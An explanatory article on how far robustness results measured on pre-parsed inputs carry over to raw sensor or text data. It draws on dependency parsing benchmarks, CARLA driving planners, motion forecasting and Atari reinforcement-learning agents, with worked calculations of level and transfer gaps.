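# How far robustness results carry over from pre-parsed inputs to raw sensor or text data

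## What a test leaves out when its inputs are already parsed

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when something disturbs its input or surroundings, such as heavy rain, a typing error or a person behaving oddly. Researchers measure it by running the system with and without the disturbance and comparing the scores. In many of these tests, the system receives structured input, meaning data that somebody has already labelled or parsed, such as a list of nearby objects, a table of features or a correct transcript. Once deployed, the system has to start from raw input (camera images, laser scans, sound, program files, free text) and extract the structure itself. In most fields, it is an open question whether robustness results on structured input also hold for raw input, largely because few studies measure this directly.

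A driving simulator can use two lines to describe a pedestrian stepping out from in front of a delivery van parked at the kerb. The first line lists a stationary van on the right-hand side, with its rear end 14 metres ahead. The second lists a pedestrian 21 metres ahead on the same side, moving left at 1.3 metres per second. A planner, the program that chooses the car's speed and path, reads those two lines and brakes.

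The camera image of the same moment shows only a large white shape and, at its edge, a head, one shoulder and part of a leg, perhaps a few hundred pixels out of two million. If the sun is low behind the van, those pixels are nearly black. Before the planner can brake, another program has to work out that a person is there, how far away she is and which way she is moving. The object list already gives all of this without error, even for the half of the pedestrian that the van hides.

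### Notation and three gaps

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write a camera-guided machine as a chain of four functions, and their notation works well outside driving too. Let *s* be the true state of the scene (the van, the pedestrian, their positions and speeds) and *e* everything else in the environment that affects the sensors, such as light, rain or dirt on the lens. The sensors produce raw data:

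*o* = *g*(*s*, *e*)

A parser *h* turns the raw data *o* into an estimate of the state *s*, *ŝ* = *h*(*o*). For sensor data, engineers usually call the parser the perception system. The decision component *π* turns the estimate into an action, *u* = *π*(*ŝ*). In a car this component is the planner, and elsewhere it might be a classifier or a language model. The action changes the scene, and a function *f* gives the next state, *f*(*s*, *u*).

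A structured test skips *g* and *h* and scores *π*(*s*), while a raw test scores *π*(*h*(*g*(*s*, *e*))). Only the raw test includes *e*, so fog, for example, cannot affect a planner that reads object lists unless a tester writes its effects into the list.

Three measures follow, and it pays to keep them apart:

- The level gap is the score on structured input minus the score on raw input, with no disturbance in either test.
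- The robustness drop is the score without a disturbance minus the score with it, within one kind of input.
- The transfer gap is the robustness drop on raw input minus the robustness drop on structured input, for matching disturbances (the pedestrian sets off half a second later in both tests, say).

*S*₀ and *S*₁ are the structured scores without and with the disturbance, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the corresponding raw scores. The level gap is *S*₀ − *R*₀. The transfer gap is (*R*₀ − *R*₁) − (*S*₀ − *S*₁), which rearranges to (*S*₁ − *R*₁) − (*S*₀ − *R*₀), the amount by which the difference between structured and raw scores grows when the disturbance is added. Computing it takes all four scores, but most published comparisons include only *S*₀ and *R*₀, which place no useful limit on the other two. A system may score twenty points lower on raw input than on structured input in good weather,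 then lose three points on both in the rain. Another may score equally well on both in good weather but do far worse on raw input in bad weather.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make this less abstract. Suppose a planner with correct object lists succeeds in 90% of cases, and in 85% under some disturbance. Its parser gets the scene right in 95% of cases normally and in 80% under the disturbance. After a wrong parse, the planner still succeeds 20% of the time. (That figure should not be zero. As Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, point out, mistaking one kind of obstacle for another does no harm if the car stops or steers around it anyway.)

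If parsing errors strike easy and hard cases alike, the raw scores are simple averages:

- without the disturbance, 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865
- with the disturbance, 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72

| | No disturbance | Disturbance | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured input | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Raw input | 0.865 | 0.72 | 0.145 |
| Structured minus raw | 0.035 | 0.13 | |

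The structured test shows a loss of 5 points and the raw test a loss of 14.5, so the transfer gap is 9.5 points. Nearly all of the extra loss comes from the parser. An additional 15% of cases start from a wrong parse, which lowers expected success in each case by 0.65, from 0.85 to 0.20.

If the disturbance does not affect the parser and everything else stays the same, the parser is still right in 95% of cases and the level gap is still 3.5 points. But the disturbed raw score becomes 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.8175, a drop of 4.75 points, which is slightly smaller than the structured drop. Two systems with the same level gap can therefore have very different transfer gaps, here 9.5 points and roughly zero.

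A second problem, which is harder to see, is the assumption behind the word "alike". Suppose a planner given correct object lists succeeds in 85 of 100 disturbed cases (the easy ones) and fails in 15 (the hard ones). The parser gets 20 of the 100 wrong, and the planner still succeeds in 4 of those 20. These rates don't show which cases, easy or hard, the parser gets wrong.

If all 20 parsing errors fall on easy cases, the planner succeeds on the 65 easy cases with a correct parse and on 4 with a wrong one, so raw success is 0.69. If the errors instead fall on all 15 hard cases, which the planner would fail anyway, and on only 5 easy ones, 80 easy cases keep a correct parse. With 4 successes on wrong parses as before, raw success is 0.84. Those 4 can all come from the 5 easy cases with wrong parses, so no wrong parse has to turn a hard case into a success.

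So the same component scores allow a raw success rate anywhere from 0.69 to 0.84. The drop from the undisturbed 0.865 could be as large as 17.5 points or as small as 2.5, compared with 5 on structured input, so the transfer gap could be positive or negative. In general, if *a* is the structured success rate and *p* the rate of correct parses, the share of cases with both a correct parse and a success lies between *a* + *p* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *p*. The product *ap*, which the simple average uses, is one value in that range.

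Real driving probably includes some cases that are hard for both the parser and the planner, and others that are hard only for the parser. The pedestrian in front of the van is hard for both, because the parser has few pixels to work with and the planner has little braking distance. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an empty road at night is very hard to detect from camera images, but a planner that is given an object list can easily avoid them.

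### Where the two tests part

Parsing errors and their distribution account for much of the difference between the tests, though not for all of it. Using the van and the pedestrian again:

- The parser makes mistakes. Piazzoni and colleagues sort those of a driving system into missed or phantom objects, wrong classes, wrong measurements (position, size) and errors that change over time, as when a tracker loses an object it had a moment earlier.
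- Mistakes cluster. A detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will quite likely miss her in the next, because the van has not moved, and a planner can bridge one missing frame far more easily than twenty in a row.
- The structure discards information. An object list with no field for gaze omits the fact that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, which the image may well show, so on this count raw input can come out ahead.
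- Some disturbances of the structure match no real scene. A tester who moves the listed pedestrian two metres sideways, into the van's engine, has not made a realizable perturbation (one that some change in the real object or scene could produce), and a failure there may never happen on a road.
- Other disturbances exist only in raw data. Weather and sunlight act on the sensors, and nothing in a correct object list changes when the sun comes out.
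- Errors can build up in closed loop, where the system's outputs change what it receives next: a late detection delays the braking, and the next image comes from a car that is closer and faster than it should be. An open-loop test scores the outputs against recorded data, so this never gets started.
- Training on clean structure can leave the decision component with no defence against dirty structure. If every object list in training was correct, the planner had no occasion to learn when to discount one.

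These differences do not all bias the score in the same direction. A system can look more fragile on structured input than it would be in use, either because the test includes impossible disturbances or because parsing discarded information. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the structured score as an upper limit and lower it to estimate robustness in use.

### Why anyone tests on parsed input

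Testing on raw sensor data in simulation takes a lot of computation. Piazzoni and colleagues list the usual reasons for testing vehicles in simulation, which are that nobody gets hurt, thousands of scenarios can run, and most of them can be repeated exactly. Much of that advantage shrinks when the simulator also has to produce sensor data, because a synthetic camera has to render images at the resolution and rate of the physical one, and every additional sensor on the car adds more computation. The synthetic data also isn't quite the same as data from real sensors. Piazzoni and colleagues cite work in which perception programs trained on synthetic images transferred poorly to real ones, and the reverse.

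Repeatability matters especially for robustness tests, because they measure a drop in performance between two runs. If the light, the traffic and the sensor noise also changed between runs, some of the drop comes from those changes. With object lists, a tester can delay a pedestrian by half a second and keep everything else the same.

A structured test also locates the fault, because if *s* is correct by construction and the car still hits the pedestrian, the problem is in *π*. A failure on raw input is harder to attribute. Piazzoni and colleagues mention a fatal crash in 2018 whose leading cause was a perception error that the vehicle did not handle adequately, a description that could justify work on both *h* and *π*.

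A tester can compromise between parsed and raw inputs by feeding the planner the output of a perception error model, a program that turns the true object list into the kind of faulty list a real perception system would report. Another option is to run a modest number of scenarios with both kinds of input and use the paired results to estimate the raw-input results for the remaining scenarios.

### How language processing moved to raw text

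Computational linguists dealt with this problem years ago through a public competition. The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) runs shared tasks, in which teams train and test their programs on the same data. Several of these tasks concerned dependency analysis. For every word in a sentence, the program finds the word it depends on and labels the relation. In "the driver saw the pedestrian", for example, "pedestrian" depends on "saw" as its object.

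Linguists call such a program a dependency parser, but in the notation above it is the decision component *π*. The tokenizer, which cuts text into words, and the tagger, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, make up *h*. To avoid confusion, we call *π* the "syntax analyser".

The test data in the 2006 and 2007 CoNLL tasks came with correct word boundaries and tags. Zeman, Popel and colleagues (2017), in *CoNLL 2017 Shared Task*, credit those tasks with setting the direction of the field for years but criticize them for providing input that no real application receives. The 2017 task therefore started from raw text, in 81 test files covering 49 languages. Teams interested only in syntax could use word boundaries and tags predicted by a baseline program, UDPipe, but no team was given the correct ones.

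The change made the standard measure, the labelled attachment score, unusable in its original form. This score is the percentage of words with the right parent and the right label, so the program and the human annotators must agree on what the words are. The organisers therefore first aligned the program's words with the correct ones, then computed precision (correct relations divided by the words the program produced) and recall (correct relations divided by the words in the reference), and took their harmonic mean. A relation can count as correct only if both of its words have counterparts in the reference. A misplaced sentence boundary also always makes at least one relation wrong.

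The best system, from Stanford, averaged 76.30, and the UDPipe baseline 68.35. These averages hide how much the difficulty of parsing varies between languages. Straka and Straková (2017) report results by language for an improved version of UDPipe in *Tokenizing, POS Tagging, Lemmatizing and Parsing UD 2.0 with UDPipe*. On the main English test set, it scored 99.03 for finding the words. On Hebrew, where one written token often holds several grammatical words, it scored 85.16 for words and 57.86 for syntax. When they switched off the step that splits such tokens but left the syntax analyser unchanged, the word score fell to 57.12 and the syntax score to 26.11.

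The task ran again in 2018, with 82 test sets in 57 languages. The top average was 75.84, but Zeman, Hajič and colleagues (2018), in *CoNLL 2018 Shared Task*, warn against comparing it with the year before because the mix of languages had changed. They also acknowledge that a leak had raised the 2017 scores for Buryat, Kurmanji and Upper Sorbian, three languages with almost no training data. The organisers had trained the models that supplied word boundaries and tags for these languages on the test data itself, predicting each tenth of it from the other nine. The teams still received predicted structure, but the predictions were much better than anyone could have made in practice, so the input was partly clean without being labelled as such. In 2018 the organisers dropped this arrangement as unrealistic, and the three languages became much harder.

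Subtracting the 2007 scores from the 2017 scores would mean little, because the languages and the annotation scheme changed along with the input. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*. They trained and ran the same type of syntax analyser with different tags on eleven languages from eleven families. It averaged 81.79 with correct tags and 77.72 with tags from a real tagger, barely better than the 77.52 it averaged with no tags. The gap of about 4 points between correct tags and a real tagger's tags is only a partial one, because the word boundaries stayed the same.

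The accuracy of the tagger was a poor guide to the size of the gap. For Irish the tagger was right on 92.84% of words and for Wolof on 93.85%, yet the gap was 1.3 points in Irish and 6.9 in Wolof. Part of the reason may be where the errors fall. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez found them concentrated on words missing from the training data and in uncommon syntactic constructions. They then gave the analyser correct tags *only* for the words that the tagger had got wrong, about 5% of the total, and masked all the others. The average rose to 79.95, which is more than half of the whole benefit of correct tags. In the terms of the worked example, that looks closer to the 0.69 end than to the 0.84 end: the errors land on cases that correct structure would have turned into successes. (The comparison is a little generous, since an unmasked tag also tells the analyser that the word is a tricky one.)

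In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers*, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2020) saved part-of-speech taggers at successive stages of training, from 60% accuracy upwards, so that the errors would resemble those of a real weak tagger rather than random noise. Parsers trained on correct tags got steadily worse as the tags at test time got worse. Parsers trained on the output of the same tagger used at test time hardly changed, whatever its accuracy, but they gained almost nothing from the tags.

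The gap between very accurate tags and correct ones was surprisingly large. In four further languages, with taggers between 97.5% and 98.3% accurate, predicted tags beat no tags in only two, and there with only one of the two analysers tested and by at most 0.2 points. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez infer that most of the benefit comes between 98% and 100% accuracy. If so, perfect structure is a special case whose results an ordinary parser will not gradually approach as it improves, and a test on pre-parsed inputs measures performance only in that case.

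The tags got worse because the taggers were weaker, while the text stayed the same, so even this is not a full robustness result. Measuring a transfer gap would require taking sentences with, for instance, typing errors and analysing them twice, once with correct words and tags and once from the raw text.

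## Driving planners given object lists and planners given camera and lidar data

Driving research has separate benchmarks for structured and raw input. With structured input, the planner doesn't have to find road users, such as cyclists, in images. nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on about 300 hours of recorded driving in four cities, supplies structured input. Ten times a second, it gives the planner a detailed map, a route and the positions of nearby road users over the last two seconds, and the planner returns a path for the car. Waymax, a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo, also gives planners the state of the scene directly. Waymo's motion dataset describes each road user as a three-dimensional box with a type, a speed and a heading.

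CARLA, an open-source simulator, allows both kinds of test. On the sensor track of its public leaderboard, an agent receives a route and simulated data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and must work out everything else from these. A program can also read the true positions of all road users directly from the simulator, and researchers call agents that do this privileged. Both kinds of planner can therefore drive the same roads, which makes CARLA the obvious place to look for level gaps.

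### Eight planners in one simulator

In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues ran eight planners in CARLA under one scoring system. Three use raw input: TF++ (a front camera and lidar), InterFuser (several cameras and lidar) and TCP (a front camera and the car's own measurements). Another three are privileged: PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules; CaRL, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning); and PlanT 2.0, a neural network that learned to imitate PDM-Lite.

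The remaining two planners, Diffusion-Planner and MTR+MPC, come from research on the nuPlan and Waymo datasets. They also use structured input, but Atasever and colleagues had to convert CARLA's data into the formats the networks were trained on.

The main measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route the car completes multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor is 1/(1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ), where *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c*ⱼ is the weight of each, so a drive without infractions is not penalized. Atasever and colleagues averaged the scores over four sets of routes and, separately, over short traffic scenarios, such as a turn at a junction or a car door opening into the lane.

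On the routes, PlanT 2.0 averaged 75.1, CaRL 74.4 and PDM-Lite 72.0, while TF++, the best sensor-based agent, averaged 53.6. On the short scenarios, TF++ came first with 55.9, ahead of PDM-Lite (53.1), PlanT 2.0 (53.0) and CaRL (42.8). The other two sensor-based agents scored only 25.5 and 14.7. Atasever and colleagues suggest that privileged input helps most on long drives, where perception and control errors can accumulate.

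### Do errors accumulate on the long routes?

The scores for the separate route sets don't support that explanation very well, although it is plausible and the mechanism certainly exists in closed loop.

| Route set | TF++ (raw) | PDM-Lite | CaRL | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 Routes | 66.4 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 89.6 |
| Town05 Short (100–500 m) | 90.2 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Town05 Long (1–2 km) | 55.3 | 50.7 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
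| Longest6 (about 1.5 km) | 2.5 | 64.0 | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| Average of all four | 53.6 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Average without Longest6 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Most of the gap comes from Longest6. Without it, TF++ is only 4 to 6 points behind the privileged agents. On Longest6, TF++ completed 4.6% of the route on average, or about 70 metres. Something other than accumulated errors probably stopped the car that early, because errors have little time to build up in 70 metres and TF++ completed 90.8% of the Town05 Short routes, most of which are much longer.

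A later version of TF++ did better on Longest6 v2, an updated version of the benchmark. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that it completed 70% of the routes and scored 23, against 73 for PDM-Lite. The performance gap on these routes is therefore large, but a route completion of 4.6% is weak evidence about its cause.

The two Town05 sets allow a fairer test because they share a town and differ mainly in length. All agents should score lower on the longer routes, since the penalty factor counts infractions per route and agents have more chances to commit them on a longer route. If perception errors accumulate, TF++ should lose more than the privileged agents. It lost 34.9 points, compared with 36.2 for PDM-Lite, 28.0 for PlanT 2.0 and 10.3 for CaRL. If we treat length as the disturbance, the transfer gap ranges from about −1 to +25 points, depending on which privileged agent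 we compare with TF++. Each set has only ten routes, so a few crashes could also change these numbers substantially.

The results depend heavily on which agents are compared, because the agents differ in architecture and training as well as input. Average scores on the routes range from 20.4 (MTR+MPC) to 75.1 (PlanT 2.0) for the five agents with structured input, and from 21.9 to 53.6 for the three sensor-based agents. Diffusion-Planner, which receives true positions and a map, scored 27.6, about half the score of TF++. Atasever and colleagues acknowledge that their study compares combinations of design choices and does not isolate the effect of any one.

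A planner can make bad decisions even with perfect input. PlanT 2.0 scored 6.7 out of 100 in the scenario where a construction site blocks the lane, although its input included the site's exact position.

### One planner with two kinds of input

Changing the input while keeping the same planner gives a cleaner measure of the level gap. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for the first version of the PlanT planner on the original Longest6 routes. The planner scored 81.4 with the simulator's object list and 57.7 with a perception module that worked from camera and lidar data, a level gap of 23.7 points.

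Most of the loss came from infractions. Route completion fell only from 94% to 88%, while the penalty factor, which is lower when the car commits more infractions, fell from 0.87 to 0.65. The perception module also had to estimate the course of the route, which CARLA supplied exactly in the structured test, so the gap includes errors in estimating the route as well as errors in finding other vehicles.

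Renz and colleagues also gave the true object list to a simple rule-based planner that assumed other vehicles would keep a constant speed. It scored 38.0, well below PlanT's score with imperfect perception.

### Forecasting from cleaned and detected tracks

To plan a path, a car needs some idea of where other road users are going. Many systems therefore include a forecaster, which uses each road user's recent track to predict its movement over the next few seconds. Forecasters are usually trained on tracks that are cleaner than those a car would have in real driving.

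The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, gets its labels from an automatic system that runs after the drive (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*). A detector finds objects in each lidar frame, and a tracker links them from frame to frame. A third program then combines all the lidar data on an object across its track and corrects its box in every frame. The corrected position at any moment can therefore depend on later frames, which a car does not have while driving.

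Ettinger and colleagues checked the automatic labels on five recordings that three people had relabelled by hand. The automatic labels had position errors similar to those of the human labels, while a detector and tracker of the kind that runs on board had a much larger average error. The automatic labels were meant to let researchers study road users' behaviour without perception noise, so testing a forecaster on them does not measure how well it handles that noise.

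Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, measured this on nuScenes, another driving dataset. They replaced the clean tracks given to two existing forecasters, AgentFormer and LaPred, with the output of seven real detection and tracking systems. Since a real tracker assigns its own identities to objects, they first had to match each detected vehicle to a labelled one at most 2 metres away.

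Their main score is forecasting average precision, which Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* after showing that simple tricks could exploit the standard measures. To count as correct, a forecast has to start from a correct detection and end within 4 metres of the vehicle's true final position. Missed and phantom vehicles both lower the score. The usual measure, average distance error, covers only vehicles that the tracker found. The results for LaPred, the stronger forecaster, were:

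| Input to LaPred | Forecasting average precision | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0.757 | 1.21 m |
| True positions, identities from a real tracker | 0.730 | 1.35 m |
| Best lidar system (VoxelNext) | 0.317 | 1.67 m |
| Best camera system (MUTR3D) | 0.198 | 1.89 m |

With the best lidar system, average precision fell by 58%, while the distance error rose by 38%. Much of the level gap probably comes from vehicles that never reached the forecaster, which a better forecaster could not fix. Tracking mattered less, since the score barely changed when Xu and colleagues kept the true positions but let a real tracker decide which detections belonged together. When they added artificial errors to the clean tracks one type at a time, misplaced positions did the most harm and swapped identities did less.

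Some of the errors probably fall on cases that were already hard. Real detectors make more errors on distant vehicles, and forecasts for those vehicles were worse even with the labelled tracks, perhaps because the labels are less accurate there. In the terms of the earlier worked example, this overlap makes the level gap smaller than it would be if the detector failed only on easy vehicles.

The forecasters also need a map, and a poorly estimated map could be worse than none. AgentFormer scored 0.388 with the true map, 0.057 with an empty one, and 0.028 and 0.034 with maps that two programs had estimated from camera images. Retraining on the estimated maps raised those last two scores to 0.341 and 0.361, and even retraining with no map gave 0.289. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez found a similar dependence in syntax analysers that had trained on correct tags.

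Retraining helped much less with the tracks. LaPred gained only 0.022 from further training on VoxelNext's output, and randomly shifting the training positions made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues give two main reasons. First, perception systems make fewer errors on the data they were trained on, so the forecaster is still trained on input that is too clean. One of the mapping programs, for example, scored 94.7 on its training data and 62.8 on new data. Second, many of the real errors are missing objects, which shifting the remaining objects does not reproduce.

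Added noise does help with a different problem, the errors that build up when a forecaster uses its own predictions as input. In *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting*, Casas, Gulino and colleagues (2020) compared their forecaster with several others, including four that predict one step at a time and use each prediction as input for the next. In training, these four received the true previous positions instead, and they became competitive only when Casas and colleagues added random noise to those positions. Small random shifts are a fair imitation of a forecaster's own drift, but not of a detector missing a lorry.

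In 2023, training perception and forecasting together did not solve these problems. UniAD, a leading system trained this way, scored 0.117, while LaPred scored 0.143 using UniAD's own detections. A later survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), still called for a benchmark that tests forecasters under realistic conditions, including detection and tracking errors.

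### Privileged teachers and sensor-based students

Many sensor-based CARLA agents learn from a privileged agent, a method known as Learning by Cheating after a 2019 paper by Dian Chen and colleagues. The privileged agent, called the teacher or expert, drives in the simulator using true positions, while the simulator records what the car's cameras and other sensors would have picked up. A second network, the student, then learns to produce the teacher's actions from the sensor data alone. This is much cheaper than paying people to drive in a simulator, and the teacher makes no perception errors.

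Some of the teacher's actions depend on information that the student never receives. In the example of the pedestrian and the delivery van, a privileged teacher may start braking while the van still hides her completely. The matching camera image shows only a parked van and an empty road, so the student cannot learn the teacher's actual reason for braking. From enough recordings like this, it may instead learn to brake for parked vans, or to treat the braking as noise and ignore it.

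Nguyen and colleagues call this visibility asymmetry and describe two related problems. The teacher knows the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it can pass very close to others. A student that copies those small margins but can only roughly estimate speed will sometimes crash. The teacher also follows a detailed route, while the student typically receives a single target point ahead. Students tend to steer straight for that point, even when another car is in the way.

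To measure the effect of the first two problems, Nguyen and colleagues modified the PDM-Lite teacher to ignore road users outside the student's camera view, adjusted for weather and time of day, and traffic lights the camera could not show. The new teacher, LEAD, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for nearby hazards even when it predicts no collision. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are. Its actions now depend partly on *e*, the conditions that affect the sensors, even though its own input contains no sensor noise.

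They then trained the later TF++ on the same amount of data from each teacher. Its score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1 when the teacher changed, although both teachers scored 73. Part of the gap in scores between privileged and sensor-based agents therefore comes from how researchers train the sensor-based ones.

Further changes to the student and its route information raised the score to 42.1. With more training data, a larger network and a different set of sensors, including radar, it reached 62. The gap to the teacher had shrunk from about 50 points to 11, although the student used raw input throughout. A level gap therefore describes two particular systems, and a figure from a few years ago may be a poor guide to performance on raw input today. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 11 points to limits of imitation, such as compounding errors and a student that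 never learned to recover after leaving the route. Compounding errors may well matter after all, though their study does not isolate that effect.

### Matched changes for both kinds of planner

The comparisons on identical routes, the tests of PlanT with two versions of its input, and the tests of forecasts from detected tracks all measure level gaps. Transfer gaps are harder to measure because the easiest disturbances to apply can be used on only one kind of planner.

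In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) altered object lists to find out what their planner had learned. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in the car's own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, the planner failed to react. When they placed the car closer to the obstacle than usual, it planned a path that ended in a collision. They chose object lists for these tests partly because controlled changes to images and lidar data are difficult and time-consuming.

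Their benchmark results include something close to a matched disturbance. They tested PlanT 2.0 on 20 long routes in the simulated town Town13, once after training that included the town and once after training that excluded it. The same two tests had already been run on TF++, and Nguyen and colleagues later repeated them with TFv6, the improved student. The scores are a version of the driving score with the penalty adjusted for distance.

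| | Town13 in training | Town13 withheld | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (structured) | 28.6 | 13.4 | 15.2 | 53% |
| TF++ (raw) | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 57% |
| TFv6 (raw) | 14.7 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 72% |

An unfamiliar town should affect both the parser, because the streets look different, and the decision component, because their layout differs too. As a share of the starting score, both sensor-based planners, TF++ and TFv6, lost more than PlanT 2.0, although for TF++ the difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores. The transfer gap as defined so far, in points, would make the sensor-based planners more robust, at −12.4 for TF++ and −4.6 for TFv6. But a gap in points is not very informative when the score on raw sensor data is already close to zero, and TF++ had fewer than 5 points to lose.

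The match is also imperfect. The architectures differ, and the training data changed while the test routes stayed the same. Almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's original training data came from Town13, and its developers replaced it with repeated data from other towns, which reduced the variety of the training data as well as the planner's exposure to Town13's streets.

The construction-site experiment could allow a closer comparison. CARLA can simulate the altered site and render it for a camera-based planner, while a privileged planner receives the corresponding object list. If both planners had learned from the same teacher on the same roads, both might swerve for cones in the wrong lane. In that case, the object-list test would have found a real weakness of the camera-based planner without using any images.

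## Atari agents given object positions and agents given pixels

In games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, researchers can apply the same disturbance to an agent that receives pixels and an agent that receives object positions, which is hard to do in driving. The console stores a game's changing state in 128 bytes of memory. Overwriting some of those bytes changes the game itself, so both agents can face exactly the same change. Both can also learn by the same method, which in the studies below is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that lets an agent play and then makes the actions that worked better than expected more likely, in small steps.

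### Object lists from the console's memory

The standard Atari research software supplies images and scores but no object lists. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) added two ways to get them. One searches the image for each object's known colours in the places where that object can appear. The other decodes the positions directly from memory and is about 50 times faster. To find out what each byte holds, Delfosse and colleagues had people and programs play the games while the colour method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with the objects. They could also alter a byte and check what happened on the screen.

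The memory method keeps listing objects that are blinking or hidden behind others, so agents that use it get information missing from the picture. This advantage is similar to that of privileged driving agents. But the method leaves out the walls and mazes that the picture shows, because it treats them as background.

### Six inputs for one algorithm

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on 12 games with six kinds of input:

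- Pixels: the last four frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale.
- Object masks: the same frames with everything outside the objects' bounding boxes blanked out.
- Binary masks: white boxes where the objects are, on a black background.
- Class masks: boxes again, with one shade for each class of object.
- Planes: a separate black-and-white image for each class, so that Pong's ball and paddles never share an image.
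- Semantic vector: a list of numbers, such as positions and sizes, with no image at all.

OCAtari supplied the objects for the last five. The image-like inputs all suit a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, whereas a vector needs a different kind of network. Comparing pixels with planes is therefore cleaner than comparing pixels with vectors, which also changes the network.

Without any disturbance, structured input did not always lead to a better score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent given planes scored 380, the pixel agent 290 and the vector agent 49. The level gap is +89 points for planes and −241 for the vector, although both inputs come from the same extracted objects.

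### Changes of appearance and changes of rules

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, used the same knowledge of the console's memory to build modified games. Some modifications change only how the game looks. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten bytes hold the colours of the cars. Setting them to zero turns every car black without changing how the cars move.

Other modifications change how the game behaves. In normal Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. In the "Lazy Enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it. The program does this by overwriting the paddle's position at every step. (Pong stores that position in two places, and overwriting the wrong one has no effect, because the game restores it at the next step.)

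In the notation from the first section, colour is part of *e*, so recolouring a car does not change the state *s*. A new rule changes *f*, so it alters what happens in the game whether the agent receives object positions or pixels.

A lower score after a rule change could mean that the game has become harder. Delfosse and colleagues checked this for Lazy Enemy by training new PPO agents on the modified version. These agents scored 18.1, while agents trained on normal Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent became lazy. The modified game can still be won, so the drop came from what the original agents had learned.

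Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a similar test with people. About 130 volunteers each practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played a modified version. Average scores rose on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games. Pixel agents' scores fell sharply on many of the same versions. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her, and she can also score by punching them. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0.

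### Scores before and after each change

The table below compares three of the inputs that Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results from three training runs with ten games each. Every agent trained only on the original game. The transfer gaps are calculated from the published scores, and a positive number means that the pixel agent lost more points.

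| Game and change | Pixels | Planes | Vector | Transfer gap, planes | Transfer gap, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours for both boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 100 → 100 | +98.1 | +98.7 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.2 → 33.3 | 30.4 → 30.3 | +8.8 | +8.6 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 | +7,498 | +7,106 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 21.0 → −4.4 | 21.0 → 12.4 | 21.0 → −21.0 | +16.8 | −16.6 |
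| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.2 → 7.8 | 30.4 → 0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 | −3,862 | +289 |

In Boxing, the level gap between agents given object positions and agents given pixels is 3.7 points, and the transfer gap is 98.7 points. The 95% interval for the pixel agents' score after recolouring runs from −10 to 5, so chance explains little of the transfer gap.

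The test's design partly explains these large positive gaps. The vector contains no colour, so recolouring cannot affect it, and the transfer gap is essentially the drop in the pixel agent's performance. This depends on what the designer includes in the vector. OCAtari also records each object's colour, and an agent that received this information could come to rely on it.

Changes in appearance can also affect an agent's input through the class labels. One version of the maze game Amidar replaces the enemy warriors with pigs without changing the rules. The pixel agent's score barely changed, from 565 to 555, but the score of the agent with planes fell from 526 to 108. Perhaps the pigs were assigned to a plane that had been empty during training. This is only a guess, because the class masks depend on the same sort of labels and the score of the agent that used them did not drop.

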